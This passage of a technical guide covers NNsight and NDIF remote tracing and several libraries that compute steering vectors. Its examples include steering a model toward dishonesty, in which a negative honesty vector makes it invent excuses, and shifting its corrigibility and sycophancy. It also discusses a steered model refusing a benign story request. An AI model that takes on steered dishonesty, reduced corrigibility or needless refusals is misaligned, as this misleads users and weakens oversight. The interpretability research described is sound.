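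5. The user's code continues until it needs another value (here the final scores) or reaches its end. The model then carries on with whatever layer 12's output contains at that moment.

NNsight still uses the forward hooks described in the first section, but the user writes one block of code from top to bottom instead of a separate function for each hook and a dictionary to carry values between them.

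After the block ends, NNsight discards everything the user hasn't saved. Forgetting `.save()` is an easy mistake because the code inside the block still works, and the value is missing only afterwards. For lists and plain numbers, NDIF recommends `nnsight.save(x)`, which also works on objects that already have a `save` method.

NNsight uses the names in the Hugging Face code, which differ between models. The layers are in `model.layers` for Gemma and Llama but in `transformer.h` for GPT-2, and `print(model)` shows the full list. An experiment written for one architecture needs editing before it runs on another. *nnterp* (2025) presents a library that avoids this by adding a uniform set of names on top of NNsight. The library keeps the Hugging Face implementation underneath and checks that the names point to the right places. TransformerBridge has a similar aim. NNsight by itself supports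 the widest range of models, since it can wrap any PyTorch network, including image models and a user's own experimental models.

### An edit, a gradient and two prompts

To change an activation, assign to it:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    before = layers[12].output.clone().save()
    layers[12].output[:] = 0
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

As with the plain hook, every token in the vocabulary ends up with the same score. `clone()` is necessary because `[:] = 0` overwrites the numbers in place. Without the clone, `before` would refer to the same tensor and contain only zeros. For steering, the middle line becomes `layers[12].output[:] += alpha * v`. An SAE can run inside the block like any other PyTorch module.

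Older NNsight examples write `.output[0]` for a layer. As in the SAELens guide's example, this is wrong when the layer returns a plain tensor, and it may not raise an error. The old line `layers[12].output[0][:, -1] = 0` was meant to zero the last token's vector. Applied to a plain tensor, it zeroes the last of the 2,304 coordinates at every token of the first prompt. Printing the output's shape before the edit catches this mistake in a few seconds.

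Gradients need a second block inside the first:

```python
paris, rome = (model.tokenizer.encode(w, add_special_tokens=False)[0]
               for w in (" Paris", " Rome"))

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    h = layers[12].output
    last = model.output.logits[0, -1]
    lead = last[paris] - last[rome]
    with lead.backward():
        grad = h.grad.save()
```

For each coordinate at each token, `grad` gives the rate at which Paris's lead over Rome changes as that coordinate increases. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. It multiplies each gradient by the difference between the France and Italy activations and adds up the products. A forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every layer and position, while the sweep in the TransformerLens section needed 52 patched runs.

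In the toy model, the estimate is exact at the final stream because only a matrix multiplication follows. "Bride" leads "court" by 1.6 times the second number in that stream, so the gradient is (0, 1.6). The wedding and trial streams, (−3, 4) and (−3, −4), differ by (0, 8), so the estimate is 1.6 × 8 = 12.8, which is the true change from −6.4 to 6.4. At an earlier layer, the estimate can be well off because the remaining attention and MLP parts don't respond in proportion to a change. It is best for choosing which patches are worth running in full.

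A third kind of block runs two prompts together:

```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("The capital of France is"):
        france = layers[12].output[:, 4].save()
    with tracer.invoke("The capital of Italy is"):
        italy = layers[12].output[:, 4].save()
```

NNsight combines the prompts into one batch and runs the model once. Each `invoke` has its own thread and receives only the rows that belong to its prompt. The country is at position 4 in both prompts, and `france - italy` is the difference that attribution patching needs at that position.

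When the experiment has to copy something from one prompt to the other, it is simpler to pass both as a list and use the row numbers:

```python
prompts = ["The capital of France is", "The capital of Italy is"]

with model.trace(prompts):
    layers[12].output[1, 4] = layers[12].output[0, 4]
    patched = model.output.logits[1, -1].save()
```

This does a complete activation patch in one pass. In a similar example with Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues copy the activation for "Colosseum" at layer 5 into a prompt that asks for the city of the Louvre, and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome.

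### Why the order of the lines matters

The following trace fails, although each line is fine on its own:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    late  = layers[20].output.save()
    early = layers[12].output.save()
```

When the code gets layer 20's output, the model has already passed layer 12 and won't compute it again. The second line therefore never receives its value, and the trace ends in an error or hangs. Swapping the lines fixes it. Gradients need the opposite order, layer 20 before layer 12, because the backward pass starts at the output. The code also has to read any `.output` it needs before it enters the `backward()` block.

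If an analysis must return to an earlier layer, another `tracer.invoke()` call without a prompt starts a new thread with access to the whole batch from the first layer on.

During text generation, `for step in tracer.iter[:]` loops over the generated tokens without a fixed end, so after the last token it keeps waiting for another. NNsight then prints a warning and skips all the code after the loop. With `tracer.iter[:5]`, the loop ends after five tokens and the rest of the block runs.

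The ordering rule is newer than the library. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, the code in the block ran before the model did. `layers[12].output` returned a placeholder, and NNsight recorded each operation on it as a node in an "intervention graph". At the end of the block, the library attached the pieces of this graph to the modules they depended on and ran the graph and the model together. Because it sorted the operations by module, the order of two independent reads shouldn't have mattered. The graph only had to be free of loops, so an edit at layer 12 could not depend on the output of layer 20 from the same run, which is still impossible with any tool.

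During recording, `h` was only a placeholder with no value, so Python couldn't evaluate a condition such as `if h.norm() > 200:`. Since version 0.5 the code works with real tensors, so ordinary conditions and `print` behave as expected. For most people that is worth the stricter ordering. The change did give up one advantage of the graph, which was a self-contained JSON file that a researcher could archive with the results.

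### Sending a trace to NDIF

To run an experiment on NDIF, name a model that the service hosts and add `remote=True`:

```python
big = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B")

with big.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    h = big.model.layers[60].output[:, -1].save()
```

The first line leaves out `dispatch=True`, so the user's computer downloads only small files such as the model's configuration and tokenizer. NNsight uses these to build an empty copy of the model, with all the modules and shapes but no weights, so a laptop is enough. The configuration comes from Hugging Face, so anyone who wants to use Llama through NDIF must first accept Meta's licence there.

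Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how NDIF handles a request. NNsight sends the prompt and the experiment to NDIF's web server, which queues them for that model. Each of the model's graphics cards holds a slice of the weights and receives the full experiment. When the experiment reads an activation that is spread over several cards, NDIF joins the pieces, runs the experiment on the whole tensor, and splits it up again. NDIF stores the saved values on the server and notifies the user's computer when the job is done. NNsight then downloads the values and fills in `h`. The weights and all unsaved activations stay on the server.

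The NNsight and NDIF paper describes a version of the library that sent each experiment as an intervention graph. The current library no longer builds this graph, so it must be sending the block's code and the values that code uses.

All users share one loaded copy of each model. This works because an intervention changes activations during a single run, not the weights, so the next user gets the original model. Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, also ran experiments on a remote cluster, but it let researchers execute arbitrary code, so each needed a separate copy of the model. With separate copies, ten users of Llama 3.1 405B would need 8.1 TB of memory instead of 810 GB.

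Users share the models NDIF hosts, and at the time of the paper, NDIF ran the requests for each model one after another. In a load test, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 users who each asked for one layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and the waits became less predictable. If each request takes half a second, the hundredth user in line waits about 50 seconds. The researchers planned to shorten the wait by running several users' prompts in one batch. Since January 2026, the library has displayed whether a job is queued, running or finished, and for how long, according to NDIF's *Releases* (2026).

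Because jobs wait in a queue, it helps to find mistakes before submitting them. `model.scan` runs a trace with stand-in tensors that have shapes but no values, which catches many indexing errors. Testing on a small model from the same family is even better. Llama 3.1 8B has the same module names as the 405B version, so often only the model name and layer numbers need to change.

### Keeping the downloads small

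Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens at two bytes per number, the amount of data to transfer depends heavily on what the user saves. The last column assumes a connection of 60 MB per second, the speed Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had in one of their tests.

| What the trace saves | Numbers | Size | Download time |
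|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer and token | 126 × 1,000 × 16,384 | 4.1 GB | 69 seconds |
| Final scores, every token | 1,000 × 128,256 | 257 MB | 4 seconds |
| Residual stream, every layer, last token only | 126 × 16,384 | 4.1 MB | 0.07 seconds |
| One score difference per layer | 126 | 252 bytes | negligible |

Anything inside the block runs on the server, so the experiment can do its arithmetic there and send back only the answer. The next example applies the logit lens to every layer and returns one number for each:

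```python
import nnsight

paris, rome = (big.tokenizer.encode(w, add_special_tokens=False)[0]
               for w in (" Paris", " Rome"))

with big.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    leads = nnsight.save([])
    for layer in big.model.layers:
        h = big.model.norm(layer.output[:, -1])
        scores = big.lm_head(h)[0]
        leads.append((scores[paris] - scores[rome]).item())
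```

The loop must go through the layers in the order the model computes them. It also applies the model's final normalisation. The code creates the list inside the block, so the list exists on the server, where the code fills it.

The position of `.save()` determines how much the user downloads. `layer.output.save()[:, -1]` saves the activations for every token and then selects the last, whereas `layer.output[:, -1].save()` saves only the last token's activations.

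Experiments with several runs can use a session, which groups traces into one request. The second trace can use a value from the first without sending it through the user's computer, and the whole group waits in the queue only once. The 52 patched runs of the earlier sweep could be sent as one session. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also use a session to train a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the model made of two narrow matrices whose product adjusts one module's output. The server runs the training loop and returns only the finished matrices.

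### Benchmarks from 2024

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on NDIF and on a cluster node with four H100 cards. They used a batch of 32 sentences from a standard test set in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. A researcher using the node must first load the model, which NDIF already has in memory. All times are in seconds, and the last column is calculated from the other four.

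| Model | Node, set-up | Node, one run | NDIF, set-up | NDIF, one run | Runs until the node is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | about 114 |

The NNsight and NDIF paper concludes that remote execution improves the running time for models of 3 billion parameters and more. Its measurements support this only if loading time is included. Without loading time, a patching run took longer on NDIF at every model size listed, because the request and the result have to cross the network. Someone with four free H100 cards and a few hundred runs to do is better off using those cards. NDIF is useful mainly to the many people who don't have such hardware, and for models too large to fit on it.

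A second comparison was with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each host a few layers of a large model and pass the activations along. Petals was about as fast as NDIF at plain text prediction but much slower at patching, because it can't run a user's code on the machines that hold the layers. Instead, it sends the activations to the user, who changes them and sends them back. With a 1,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's activations come to 33 MB, so at 60 MB per second the round trip would add about 1.1 seconds to each intervention. The comparison ran on private copies of both systems with a single graphics card, so it leaves out the delays of a real volunteer network.

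The paper also compared NNsight with other libraries on the same node, without NDIF. With Llama 3.1 8B, patching took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds in NNsight, TransformerLens and two smaller libraries, pyvene and baukit, so patching speed is no reason to choose one over another for local work on a model of that size. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model, compared with 6.0 for NNsight, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. Its patching was also almost three times slower on the older GPT-2 XL.

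All these figures are now out of date, because NNsight has since replaced the mechanism they measured and TransformerLens has a new loader that keeps the Hugging Face model. The general pattern probably still holds, because the two delays behind the NDIF results, loading a model and sending data over a network, remain.

### Who can use NDIF, and for which models

Access requires a free key, which users request through NDIF's *Get Started* page. NNsight looks for the key first in the environment variable `NDIF_API_KEY`, then in the stored secrets of a Google Colab notebook, then in its own settings. Storing the key in either of the first two places keeps it out of the code, which matters if the notebook ends up in a public repository.

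NDIF's pages differ on who can use the service. The sign-up page describes all models as open for public use. NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the computing resources to research and education users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, though NNsight itself is available worldwide. These users create an account through CILogin, a service for logging in with a university identity. *Remote Execution*, the manual for lmprobe, a small independent library that trains classifiers through NDIF, also warns of US-only access. Researchers outside the US should assume that the stricter rule applies and find a US collaborator, or ask NDIF, before designing a study around the service. People who qualify but don't program can use Workbench, NDIF's web application.

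In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed four models. It marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Hot presumably means the model is already in memory, and warm that the service has to load it first. NDIF uses one server with eight H200 cards and six servers with four A40 cards each, all on Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois. The eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. DeepSeek R1 needs at least another 671 GB at one byte per parameter, so that server can't hold both models at once, which is consistent with their being marked warm.

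Other models are available on demand, including intermediate checkpoints from a model's training. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell as examples. The selection changes, and the status page or the library's `ndif_status()` function shows what is currently running. The four models on NDIF's standing list are very large, but they date from July 2024 and January 2025, so the list lags behind the newest open-weight models.

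### Limits of a shared service

NDIF depends on a grant from the NSF and on computing time at one centre. If either ended, users would lose access to the remote models, just as Goodfire's users lost access to its steering service. NNsight would still work on local hardware, and NDIF's server code is public, so another institution with suitable machines could set up its own copy.

*eDIF* (2025) reports a feasibility study for a European version of NDIF. Two universities of applied sciences, in Ansbach and Heilbronn, supervised the work, the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg provided computing, and the NDIF team gave technical advice. A feasibility study does not mean that a service with stable funding exists, so European researchers should check whether anyone operates eDIF before relying on it.

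**Remote code.** The original argument that sharing a model was safe was that an intervention graph could contain only operations NNsight supported. Ordinary Python can also open files or start other programs, so a public server has to restrict it in some other way. Code that depends on a local file, an unusual package or the user's own modules may run on a laptop but fail on NDIF. Sending a one-line trace first, then adding the less common parts one at a time, makes such a failure easy to locate.

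NDIF gives no access to models such as GPT or Claude, because their developers keep the weights secret. Bau hopes this will change, and sees NDIF's design as a compromise between keeping weights secret and publishing them. A company could keep its weights on its own servers, or with a neutral host, while outside researchers examined and altered the model's activations through NNsight. The company could still withdraw the model if people misused it, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

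A company would naturally worry that someone might use such access to copy the weights. Bau proposes limiting the total amount that users can download, so that a theft would take many months or years and be noticeable. For an 810 GB model, stretching a theft over one year would mean limiting all users together to about 26 kB per second, or 2.2 GB a day, which is roughly half of what a single prompt takes in the first row of the download table. Researchers could still do a great deal within such a limit, but only if they did nearly all their computing on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the arrangement technically feasible and encourage companies to offer it. So far, every language model that NDIF names has public weights.

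## Libraries that compute steering vectors

The steering examples so far all added an existing vector v. An SAE's decoder direction can serve as v, but only if somebody has trained an SAE for the right layer and it has a feature for the trait being steered. Otherwise, a researcher can compute v from contrastive pairs, prompts that differ mainly in that trait. The libraries repeng, Dialz, AI Steerability 360 and steering-vectors automate this computation, while pyvene is a more general tool for applying interventions.

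### From pairs of prompts to one vector

Suppose the trait is cheerfulness. The recipe has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. One prompt asks the model to act extremely cheerful and the other to act extremely gloomy, and both end with the same opening words of an answer, such as "The weather".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
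3. Subtract the gloomy activation from the cheerful one in each pair, and reduce all the differences to a single vector.
4. Add a multiple of that vector at the same layer while the model generates text.

Both prompts share an ending, so their last token is the same word, and any difference in its activation must come from the instruction before it. Using many different endings helps average out effects specific to any one ending.

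Several of these libraries include contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses another kind of pair. Both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the trait and the other with the letter of the opposite answer, so here the last tokens differ. If the cheerful answer were always A, the vector would partly represent "A rather than B", so the letter of the cheerful answer has to vary from question to question.

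### Difference in means and principal components

Write dᵢ for the difference between the positive and the negative activation of pair i. There are two common ways to reduce N differences to one vector:

```
difference in means:        m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N
first principal component:  the w of length 1 that maximises  Σ (w · dᵢ)²
```

The second formula is the one *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) gives for principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the line along which the differences are largest overall. Standard PCA software first centres the data by subtracting the mean, m, and so maximises Σ (w · (dᵢ − m))², which can give a completely different vector.

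In the following four pairs, the first number stands for cheerfulness and the second for something irrelevant, such as how formal the wording is.

| Pair | Gloomy | Cheerful | Difference | Difference minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | (5, 4) | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 3) | (4, 1) | (4, −2) | (1, −2) |

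The difference in means is (3, 0), which lies entirely along the cheerfulness axis. The cross terms cancel in this example, so the principal component w lies along whichever axis has the larger sum of squares. Without centring, the sums are 40 along the first axis (4 + 4 + 16 + 16) and 16 along the second, so w is (1, 0), the same direction as the difference in means. With centring, the sums are 4 and 16, so w is (0, 1). Centring subtracts what all four pairs share, which is the cheerfulness the researcher wanted, so PCA picks out the formality of the wording instead.

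One fix is to include every difference twice, once as dᵢ and once as −dᵢ. The mean of the doubled set is zero, so centring has no effect. PCA can still pick the wrong direction if the irrelevant variation is large enough. If the second numbers in the differences were 4 and −4, their squares would add up to 64, compared with 40 for cheerfulness, and w would be (0, 1) with or without centring. The difference in means would still be (3, 0).

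PCA also doesn't determine the sign of w. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the same sum of squares, so the software may return either. If it returns the wrong one, a positive strength makes the model gloomier. The fix is to take the dot product of w with each difference and flip w if the average is negative. Here (−1, 0) gives an average of −3, so the library should flip it. For (0, 1) the average is 0, so neither sign points towards cheerfulness.

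Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the difference in means is the best vector in one specific sense. It minimises the average squared distance between a steered negative activation and its positive partner. The proof comes down to one identity:

```
average ‖dᵢ − v‖²  =  average ‖dᵢ − m‖²  +  ‖m − v‖²
```

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. In the example, the average squared distance is 14 without steering, 5 with v = (3, 0), and 15 with v = (0, 1), so steering with (0, 1) is worse than not steering. But the theorem is about distances between activations, so a vector that does well on this measure could still produce bad text.

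Im and Li also tested the three methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, with seven behaviours and the same layer for all. For each method, they chose the best of six multipliers on separate validation questions. The difference in means scored highest on all seven multiple-choice sets. On corrigibility, the readiness to accept human correction, it made 90% of the model's answers match the target, compared with 68% for PCA of the differences and 82% for the third method. That method trains a classifier to tell positive from negative activations and steers with the classifier's weights. Every percentage in the results is even, which suggests that each set had only 50 questions, so the smallest lead of six points may amount to three questions.

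The comparison is also somewhat unfair to PCA. Im and Li scaled each principal component to length 1 and tried multipliers up to 3, while the difference in means kept its natural length, which may be much greater. Their table suggests that the PCA vectors hardly affected the model, because PCA of the differences and PCA of the raw activations produced average probabilities within half a percentage point of each other on all seven sets, even though the two methods can give quite different directions. But length doesn't fully explain PCA's poor results, because when Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility along each vector, the PCA directions barely separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

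When the test used free text instead of multiple choice, the difference in means did best on only four of the seven behaviours, and the classifier did best on the other three. On corrigibility, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the gap between positive and negative steering was 7.58 points with the classifier and 2.28 with the difference in means. The difference in means is a sensible default, but it wasn't the best method for every behaviour in these tests.

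### repeng

vgel (Theia Vogel) published repeng in January 2024 together with the tutorial that the first section quoted. The library calls a steering vector a control vector. Strictly speaking, a control vector is a set of vectors, one for each layer, because repeng runs PCA separately at every layer.

Here is a shortened version of the tutorial's honesty example. It assumes that `model` and `tokenizer` hold Mistral 7B Instruct, that `facts` is a list of short true sentences, and that the function `chat` puts a user's message into the model's chat format.

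```python
from repeng import ControlModel, ControlVector, DatasetEntry

model = ControlModel(model, list(range(-5, -18, -1)))

def prompt(persona, start):
    return chat(f"Pretend you're an {persona} person making "
                "statements about the world.") + " " + start

dataset = []
for fact in facts:
    tokens = tokenizer.tokenize(fact)
    for i in range(1, len(tokens) - 5):
        start = tokenizer.convert_tokens_to_string(tokens[:i])
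        dataset.append(DatasetEntry(
            positive=prompt("honest", start),
            negative=prompt("untruthful", start)))

vector = ControlVector.train(
    model, tokenizer, dataset, method="pca_center")
model.set_control(vector, 1.5)      # later runs are steered
model.reset()                       # back to normal
```

`ControlModel` wraps the layers that the user wants to steer. Negative layer numbers count from the end, so −5 to −17 means 13 of Mistral's 32 layers, 15 to 27 counting from zero. The dataset combines one pair of personas with many suffixes, which are the beginnings of about 300 facts cut off at different points. A fact of 14 tokens gives eight pairs. Each cut removes at least a few tokens, so the model still has something to complete. On vgel's machine, recording the activations took 48 seconds and the PCA took another 20.

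Steering 13 layers makes the strength hard to interpret because the residual stream carries every addition forward. If the vectors have length 1 and point in similar directions, a strength of 2 can add up to a shift of 26 by the last of these layers, compared with a shift of 2 from steering a single layer.

#### What the honesty vector did

vgel asked the model what it would tell its boss after arriving late because of a party, and varied only the strength.

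| Strength | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | Repeats itself about a "global pandemic" |
| 2 | Promises to be honest and apologises, but gives no reason |
| 0 | Apologises and blames "unforeseen circumstances" |
| −0.3 | Admits to staying out too late at a social gathering |
| −1.5 | Claims that the party was a work event |
| −2 | Claims that the sky was green |

At negative strengths, the lies grow bolder as the strength falls, as one would hope. The results at positive strengths are less convincing. At a strength of 2, the model uses the word "honest" but never mentions the party, while at −0.3, which should make it slightly less honest, it gives the most truthful account. So the vector seems to have made the model talk about honesty more than it made the model disclose anything. Each row is also a single answer to one prompt, generated without randomness, and a small change in the prompt's wording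 might reorder the middle of the table.

In another of vgel's tests, the model had to judge whether someone who asks how to avoid going to prison has honest intentions. It answered yes with the vector added and no with the vector subtracted. The vector changed the model's opinion of somebody else, even though the training prompts concerned only the model's own statements. A vector's name describes only the prompts it came from, so a user who wants to change a specific behaviour has to test for that behaviour.

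Prompting can do some of this too. When vgel told the unsteered model to pretend to be untruthful, it produced a made-up family emergency about as plausible as the lie at −1.5. The vector's advantage is its adjustable strength, since it is hard to word a prompt for 20% less dishonesty.

#### Two problems in the PCA code

By default, repeng uses a method called `pca_diff`, which runs centred PCA on the differences. *Two bugs in repeng*, by the developer bamdad, shows a case in which the centring removes the concept entirely. To get a vector for oceans, bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed ("Tell me about oceans.") and varied the negative prompt over a list of unrelated words. All the variation among the differences then came from the unrelated words, and the resulting vector matched the first principal component of the negative prompts alone, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer.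 Vectors computed from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with 0.98 when they were computed as the difference in means.

bamdad makes no claim about repeng's normal use, where both prompts vary, and vgel's examples show that the default often works there. Centred PCA can find a trait if the trait's size varies more than anything else does. In the four-pair example, if the cheerfulness differences were 0 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, the centred squares would add up to 36 along the first axis, and PCA would choose cheerfulness. Honesty may vary like this in vgel's data, since a prompt that breaks off after "The" gives the model less to lie about than one that breaks off after half a fact. Relying on that seems unwise when an alternative is available. Safety CLI's *Repeng*, a copy of the change log, describes `pca_center` as the more accurate method. It subtracts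 the midpoint of each pair from both members, which leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2 and so has the same effect as the doubling described above.

Training the same vector twice can also give different results, because the PCA routine uses a randomised method for models with more than 500 numbers per token and repeng doesn't fix the seed. The difference is negligible for strong concepts, but bamdad measured similarities between runs as low as 0.52 for weak or abstract ones. Calling `numpy.random.seed(0)` before training makes the result repeatable, though it doesn't make a weak vector more reliable.

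#### Export and maintenance

`vector.export_gguf("honesty.gguf")` saves the vector in the file format of llama.cpp, a program that runs quantized models on ordinary computers. The vector works with any quantized version of the same model, so a user can compute it once on a graphics card and then steer on a laptop. llama.cpp also has its own PCA-based generator, `cvector-generator`, for users who want to avoid Python. repeng also adds support for SAEs and vector arithmetic for mixing two traits.

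Development appears to have stopped. According to the *repeng* page on piwheels, version 0.4.0 came out on 14 December 2024, after six earlier releases that year. The *repeng* page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, lists nothing newer. bamdad proposed a one-line fix for the random results, but no release contains it. Training also doesn't work on mixture-of-experts models, a serious gap because many large open-weight models now use this design. The package is only 14 kB, so anyone who depends on it can read all the code and keep a corrected copy.

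### Dialz

Dialz, from Cardiff University, divides the work into four successive modules. Datasets builds text pairs from two contrasting phrases and a set of sentence openings, or loads datasets from earlier studies on topics such as sycophancy and refusal. Vectors computes the steering vector, using PCA by default or the difference in means as an option. Score measures how strongly a text matches a vector by taking the dot product of the vector and each token's activation, then using the average, maximum or last value. Visualize colours each token by its dot product.

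Siddique and colleagues think repeng and steering-vectors lack datasets, scores and pictures. The scores are useful for checking a vector before steering with it. If a cheerfulness vector doesn't give new cheerful sentences higher scores than new gloomy ones, there is little point in steering with it. One of their pictures shows a hallucination vector applied to true and false sentences in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18, false words stand out, such as "Rome" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. It is a nice demonstration, but five pairs of sentences and a layer picked after viewing all 31 give little evidence of how well the vector would detect errors in general.

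The main experiment tests whether steering can reduce stereotypes. DeepSeek R1 wrote 150 prompts meant to elicit them, 50 each about race, gender and religion. Mistral 7B Instruct answered the prompts in three conditions: unchanged, with an added sentence asking for a fair and unbiased answer, and with a steering vector applied at strength 1 to layers 10 to 19. The vectors came from StereoSet, an existing dataset that contrasts stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10, and the reported scores are averages over five runs.

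| Topic | StereoSet pairs | Unchanged | Added sentence | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 500 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 242 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Religion | 78 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

Siddique and colleagues conclude that steering beats prompting on all three topics. But for gender, the difference is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each condition, so steering and prompting are about equal. The number of pairs doesn't explain the pattern, because religion had the fewest pairs and still improved more than gender.

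The race result is large, but an example in the paper raises a doubt about it. When asked for a story about a stereotypical character, the unchanged model writes one, while the steered model refuses and explains why stereotypes are harmful. A judge that rates only stereotyping would give this refusal an excellent score. Refusing may be right for that prompt, but the same vector might also make the model refuse harmless requests for stories. The experiment didn't measure helpfulness, so it wouldn't show this. The added sentence asked for a fair answer, not a refusal, so the model may not have been doing the same task in the two conditions.

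### AI Steerability 360

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM Research's toolkit, which covers much more than steering vectors. The toolkit sorts all ways of controlling a model according to where they act. In the notation below, x is the prompt, θ the model's weights and p the model.

| Control | Notation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
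| Input | p_θ(σ(x)) | The prompt | Adding worked examples |
| Structural | p_θ′(x) | The weights or architecture | Fine-tuning, merging two models |
| State | pʰ_θ(x) | Activations or attention during a run | Steering vectors |
| Output | d(p_θ)(x) | How the program picks tokens | Searching for answers with a high reward |

In the toolkit, all four kinds of control use the same pipeline and the same call to generate text, so a researcher can compare them on equal terms or combine them. This is useful because someone who wants a more cheerful chatbot doesn't care which kind of control produces it. The alternatives to a steering vector include a one-line prompt, which takes almost no effort to try, and fine-tuning, which takes longer but needs no hooks afterwards.

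The toolkit divides each activation steering method into four parts that the user can swap. An estimator computes the vector, a selector picks the layer, a transform applies the change, and a gate decides at each step whether to apply it. CAA, for instance, uses the difference in means, one layer, simple addition, and a gate that is always on. The gate deserves more attention than it usually gets. Im and Li found that steering often worsened results on questions where the model already favoured the right answer, which suggests not steering on those questions.

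A demonstration subtracts a sycophancy vector at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat, with a strength of 10. The prompt describes a researcher with firm views and asks whether the model agrees or disagrees with a claim. Without steering, the model's answer agrees with the researcher. With steering, the answer is that the model has no personal opinions and the question is still open. Miehling and colleagues reasonably call this more balanced, but, as in the Dialz example, the steered model also no longer does what the user asked, which here was to choose between agreeing and disagreeing.

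#### A comparison on one task

The paper's benchmark tests Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on IFEval, a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as writing at least 500 words without commas. One score measures how many instructions the answers follow, and a separate reward model rates their quality. The pipeline runs each prompt ten times.

PASTA, the method under test, changes the attention weights in layers 8 to 23 instead of adding a vector. This makes the model attend more to the instructions and less to the rest of the prompt. A single command tries strengths from 5 to 30 and plots the score for instruction following against the score for text quality. Instruction following was best at a strength of about 10 to 15, and both scores fell at higher strengths.

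The paper compares PASTA only with the unsteered model on this task, so it doesn't show how steering vectors compare with prompting or fine-tuning. It shows that the toolkit can run such a comparison, but users have to run it for their own trait. In a second test, on truthful answers, combining PASTA with an output control gave a better trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness than either method alone.

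Miehling and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the toolkit. It generates text through the Hugging Face library, which is much slower than an inference engine, so testing a steered model on a large benchmark takes a long time. It also makes it easy to try many settings but has no method yet for finding the best ones. The project's code page, IBM's *AISteer360*, gives instructions for installing the toolkit from source with Python 3.11 or later.

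### steering-vectors and pyvene

The steering-vectors package is the simplest of these libraries. Its main function takes a list of prompt pairs, reads the activations at the last token and returns the difference in means, according to Steering Vectors' *train_steering_vector*. PCA and logistic regression are options, and its PCA doubles the differences as described above, so centring does no harm. According to Steering Vectors' *Advanced usage*, the user can apply the vector only to tokens after a certain position, remove the vector's direction from the activation, or remove it and then add a fixed amount, much like clamping an SAE feature. The package uses ordinary PyTorch hooks, whereas repeng replaces layers with wrappers. Steering Vectors' *About* argues that wrappers need new code for every architecture and can cause surprises because they alter the model. By default, the package steers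 every layer unless the user names one. A difference that arises at layer 10 is still in the stream at layer 11, so adding the full difference at both layers counts it twice.

pyvene, from Stanford, is for researchers whose interventions have outgrown a single vector. The user describes an intervention in a Python dictionary that states which parts of the model to change and how. PyPI lists what this makes possible: several interventions in parallel or in sequence, changes to selected neurons or only at certain steps of the generation, and work on any PyTorch network, including ones that aren't transformers. Because the description is plain data, a researcher can save it and share it through Hugging Face, so that others can apply exactly the same change. For adding one vector at one layer this is more machinery than anyone needs. Its latest version, 0.1.8, dates from May 2025.

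| Library | Method | Models | Layers | Evaluation | Licence | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeng | PCA, centred by default | Hugging Face, except mixture-of-experts | A range, with one vector each | Left to the user | MIT | 0.4.0, December 2024 |
| Dialz | PCA or difference in means | Hugging Face | A list from the user | Scores and coloured text | Open source | Paper from 2025 |
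| AI Steerability 360 | Difference in means, single pairs, classifiers, and non-vector methods | Hugging Face | One for CAA, by accuracy for classifiers | Tasks, metrics and sweeps | Apache 2.0 | Paper from 2026 |
| steering-vectors | Difference in means, PCA or logistic regression | Most on Hugging Face | All, unless the user names some | Left to the user | MIT | 0.12.2 |
| pyvene | The user's own interventions | Any in PyTorch | Any place in the network | Left to the user | Apache 2.0 | 0.1.8, May 2025 |

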